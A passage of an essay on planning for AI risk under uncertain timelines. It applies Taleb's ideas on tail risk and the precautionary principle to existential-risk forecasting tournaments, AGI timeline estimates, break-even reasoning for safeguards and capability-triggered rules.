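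But accurate forecasts at enough thresholds could be combined to estimate the expected harm, and two thresholds are enough if the tail is known to be Pareto. If x has a 10% chance of exceeding 7.28 and a 1% chance of exceeding 53, the tail index is ln(10)/ln(53/7.28), or 1.16, and outcomes above 7.28 contribute 5.3 to the expected harm.

The difficulty is that the forecasts must be very accurate. If the forecaster says 1.2% instead of 1% for the higher threshold, the implied tail index falls to 1.07 and the expected harm rises to 11.4. If the forecaster says 0.8%, the expected harm falls to 3.4. So Taleb goes too far in saying that these probabilities carry no information about expected harm, but when tails are very fat, estimating that harm would require more accurate forecasts than any tournament has shown forecasters can make.

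Taleb prefers extreme value theory, which estimates the tail index from the largest past events. This is sensible for wars and pandemics, which have long historical records. A new technology may have no past extremes, so the planner has to rely on someone's judgement.

### Rare events and distant dates

Tetlock has one set of long-range forecasts old enough to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with average Brier scores of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes were no better than non-specialists at predicting border changes, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

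The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round small probabilities, and 65% of all answers were zero. The events were also not very rare, since those in 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions happened within 25 years. The study therefore shows that some forecasts can be useful decades ahead, but it provides little evidence about the far tail.

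Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes so slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, tried to adapt the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 soon enough to reward it, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

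The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are exceedance probabilities at two thresholds, and x can't exceed the whole population. If there is at most one catastrophe, the superforecasters' figures imply an expected loss from it of between 1.8% and 9% of humanity, and the experts' imply between 7.4% and 20%. For a harm with no known ceiling, two such probabilities would not put an upper limit on the expected loss.

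The numbers may depend on how people are asked for them. A reader of the announcement pointed out that in the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages had lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but the tournament had not tested this.

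The disagreement was widest on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them soon. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

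By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

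Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. One such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen. But across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts. All four forecasts erred in the same direction, probably for related reasons, so they are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be. Still, anyone who had relied on them to plan for AI would have been badly prepared. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they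 captured 0.01 million.

The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. But accuracy on the 38 short-term questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about existential risk, so it can't yet settle the disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

In July 2026, the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench. According to *The Copier Line* (2026), Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from a single round of forecasts in July 2024. AI forecasters could easily supply probabilities for the many thresholds Taleb's formula requires, but their accuracy on very rare events would be as hard to check as anyone else's.

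The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

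## Planning for AI risk without confident timelines

Planners can't wait until 2030 to find out which of the tournament's forecasters were right about AI. In Taleb's terms, x is the date on which dangerous AI arrives, or how severe its effects are, and f(x) is the harm society suffers given its preparations. If AI systems attack hospital computers, for example, the harm depends partly on whether hospitals can treat patients without them. Preparations take time, so the same AI would do less harm in 2040 than in 2028 if society used the twelve years to prepare.

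### How far apart the dates are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

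The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

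The two forecasts cover slightly different things. The panel's definition of AGI requires it to be on sale and fairly cheap, while Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel also answered before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. But these differences seem too small to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

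Forecasts also change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had reported that its timelines had barely changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them, partly because three methods of extrapolation agreed. Even under its most aggressive model at the time, the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November had less than a 4% chance. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* reports that in 2025 nearly all the forecasters it tracks moved their dates later, and that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

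### Measures that help whatever the date

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking one. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. Ord doesn't mention Taleb, but he reasons in a similar way about what to do when x is uncertain.

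Ord recommends putting somewhat more effort into preparing for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for it. He also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

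Some measures are worth taking across a wide range of forecasts. Suppose a measure costs 1 and would cut a loss of 100 by 20%. It saves 20 if the loss would otherwise occur, so its break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%. Someone who puts the chance of the loss at 10% expects a net gain of 2 − 1 = 1, and someone who puts it at 60% expects 12 − 1 = 11. Both should take the measure, even though their estimates differ by a factor of six.

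They may disagree about a second measure. If it costs 5 and saves another 20, it breaks even at 25%, so only the person who says 60% should buy it. Forecasters can also disagree about the first measure. The tournament's median forecasts of human extinction by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, on either side of the 5% break-even point. The decision also depends on knowing how well the measure works. If the first measure cuts the loss by 2% instead of 20%, it breaks even at 50%.

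Timing matters more when a planner has to choose between measures. Suppose two measures cost the same, but one is ready in 2 years and averts a loss of 10, while the other is ready in 10 years and averts a loss of 40. Each works only if it is ready before dangerous AI arrives. If AI arrives before year 2, neither helps, so only later arrivals affect the choice. Let q be the chance that AI arrives before year 10, given that it hasn't arrived by year 2. The slow measure then averts 40 × (1 − q) on average, compared with 10 for the fast one, so the slow measure is better if q is below 75%.

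Published forecasts give rough values for q, counting from January 2027. Ord breaks down the probabilities of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, by presidential term. As of March, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks would arrive before January 2029, a 48% chance that it would arrive in the following eight years, and a 24% chance that it would arrive after that. His q was therefore 48/72, or 67%.

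| Forecast | q | Average loss averted by the slow measure | By the fast measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | At most 20% | At least 32 | 10 |
| Ord | Below 50% | More than 20 | 10 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 67% | 13 | 10 |

All three should choose the slow measure, although they are forecasting somewhat different kinds of AI. But moving only 6 percentage points of Kokotajlo's forecast from after January 2037 to the eight years before it would have made the two measures equal. His forecasts have since moved earlier, so he might now choose the fast one. A planner can make this choice from a rough forecast, without naming a year, but needs some view of q.

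### Resilience instead of risk probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Ord and do not use risk probabilities. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. According to the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that insurers can price policies from records of past losses, but nobody has a comparable basis for AI risk probabilities.

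Their measures fall into four groups:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that defences require
- measures that help however AI develops
- measures that assume AI stays under human control

The third group is the closest to Taleb's advice, since it changes f without needing a forecast. The fourth depends on a claim about x and would help much less if that claim were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, through research and monitoring, so their programme would improve knowledge of x as well as change f.

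They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse. In a later essay, which the education writer Stephen Downes quotes and disagrees with, Kapoor objects that such measures restrict people because of anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when society can recover and learn from the first cases, but it gives no protection against a harm that nobody survives.

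*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes their starting point. Its author accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says this doesn't mean AI is like earlier technologies. The author still thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down would weaken defences while adversaries kept improving their attacks. So resilience can appeal to people with very different expectations about AI, though they would probably disagree about how much to spend on it.

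### Rules triggered by capability

Planners can also avoid naming a year by tying a safeguard to something AI can do. A company might promise, for example, to tighten its security once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. The rule would apply whenever a model gained that ability, whether in 2027 or later, and the company wouldn't pay for the extra security if none ever did.

Following such a rule can still require a forecast, because safeguards take time to build. In one version of their model, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If a safeguard took six months to build and had to be ready when the factor reached 1.7, work would have had to start when it was 1.2. A company following the rule would therefore have needed to forecast six months ahead. This is much easier than forecasting the date of AGI, but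 November's surprise shows that even forecasts over a few months can fail.

The current rate of progress is also hard to measure. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was that progress had doubled in speed, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A rule that took effect at exactly twice the historical rate would leave plenty of room for argument about whether the company had reached it.

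Capability may be the wrong trigger for a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If the harm depends on where people use AI, a rule could instead apply when, for example, AI starts running power stations. But a trigger based on public use would miss AI that a company uses only for its own research, which is where Lifland and colleagues expect the most dangerous acceleration.

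### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that when an action risks ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, the people proposing it must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They treat ruin as an infinite loss because its harm lasts forever. Any non-zero probability of ruin then makes the expected loss infinite, so no finite gain can make up for it.

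Their second argument is that repeating a small risk of ruin eventually makes ruin likely. Taking an action once may seem reasonable if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, but taking it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of ruin, and taking it about 46,000 times gives a 99% chance. This would apply to AI if each new generation of models carried a similar risk. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total would never exceed about 2%.

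The paper is about genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, and doesn't discuss AI. Taleb and colleagues would ban or severely limit the crops, because they can spread and interbreed with wild plants, but would allow nuclear energy on a small scale because its accidents stay local. AI seems closer to the crops by this test. Companies around the world use copies of the same few models, so a shared flaw could cause failures in many places at once. In 2023, the computer scientist Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* to explain why he had signed an open letter calling for a slowdown.

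Taleb and colleagues also say that anyone who distrusts the models should be more cautious, because uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Not knowing x is no reason to expect f(x) to be mild. Scott Alexander makes a related point about AI in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that since nobody can predict AI's effects, it is best to go ahead.

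Narayanan and Kapoor distrust AI risk probabilities as much as Taleb distrusts forecasts of extreme events. But they want to avoid restrictions based on anticipated harm, while the 2014 paper calls for such restrictions whenever ruin is possible. So distrusting forecasts isn't enough to decide the policy. That decision depends largely on whether AI could plausibly cause ruin, which is a judgement about x.

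### Taleb's views on AI

When the hosts of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast asked Taleb in 2023 whether AI that wipes out life was a tail risk, he answered "I don't think so", according to *Transcript Nassim Taleb on What Everyone Gets Wrong About Being Antifragile*. He described AI as a statistical machine with the usual defects of such machines. He said that AI was not yet running anything consequential, such as traffic lights, and that "when AI starts running these things, then we'll talk about it". He also saw nothing spreading, as a disease does in a pandemic.

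This answer fits badly with the 2014 paper, which warns that in ruin problems the evidence comes too late. Taleb could reply that the precautionary principle covers only systemic harm, and that he saw no way for AI to cause it. But he based that view on what AI was doing in 2023, and AI has since taken on more consequential work. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

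In February 2026 Taleb told Bloomberg that the rise in AI shares was fragile because it depended on a few companies, and that software firms could go bankrupt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. He called hedges essential, though he advises a fund that sells them. In October he said it was naive to believe that AI's developers must make enormous profits if AI changes the world, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026). His example was Apple, which helped create the market for personal computers and later came close to bankruptcy. This clearly applies x and f(x), since an investor could be right about AI and still lose money on AI shares.

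Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes Taleb's claim in *The Black Swan* that anyone who can predict the wheel already knows how to build one. He compares it with the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi's argument that it is baseless to say AI will probably outsmart us by 2030, because nobody can say how machines would build smarter machines. Häggström replies that her argument "proves too much", since it would count against forecasts of almost any invention, including those that arrived soon afterwards.

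### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

A trader can sell a dangerous position in minutes without asking anyone, but society's exposure to AI is shared. A country that builds careful defences may still be harmed by a model developed elsewhere, and the companies that decide how fast to build AI would bear only part of the harm. Changing f therefore often requires laws or treaties, which can be as hard to get as a good forecast.

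People can also change x more easily in AI than in finance, since governments and companies can postpone powerful AI but an ordinary investor can't postpone a crash. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would delay the arrival of powerful AI. Taleb prefers changing f partly because x is hard to change, and that premise is weaker for AI.

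The premise that people know f better than x is also doubtful for some AI risks. A hospital can switch off its computers for a day to see what happens, and a bank can test its systems against a simulated attack, but nobody can run a similar test of how society would cope with AI that is smarter than the people trying to control it. For that danger, the 20% reduction in the first break-even example would be little more than a guess.

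Taleb and colleagues warn that a new intervention meant to prevent ruin may instead create that risk. They prefer to remove the source of danger or add barriers that stop harm from spreading. By that reasoning, a pause would be better than building a powerful AI to defend against other AIs. But the AI researcher Joscha Bach argues that delay is itself the existential risk, because only advanced AI could provide defences on a planetary scale, according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence the Real Existential Risk, Says Joscha Bach*.

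If Bach is even possibly right, the infinite-loss argument can't settle whether to develop AI or delay it, because both would carry some chance of ruin and therefore an infinite expected loss. Taleb and colleagues might answer that nature has gone more than three billion years without total ruin, while new technology has almost no track record. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the technology. But nature's record is of life surviving, and it is much weaker evidence about whether a civilisation with nuclear weapons would last without AI.

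Extinction also creates a problem for Taleb's case against binary forecasts, though this is an inference from his formula, not his own claim. The threshold shortcut is exact when f is constant above K, as it is for extinction, because no more people can die than are alive. With 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 2% chance means 160 million. Counting future generations makes the loss much larger, but it is still the same at either probability. Lesser AI disasters can vary enormously in size, so Taleb's objection still applies to them.

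Taleb would reply that nobody should average ruin against gains, so a 1% chance of extinction is not acceptable just because the other 99% looks profitable. That is a serious objection to using expected deaths to justify building AI. But a planner who refuses that trade still has to pick the option with the lowest chance of ruin. If pausing and going ahead both carry some risk, the planner needs to know which risk is greater, even without a precise number for either. This is a yes-or-no forecast of the kind Taleb dismisses, and nobody could check it after an extinction.
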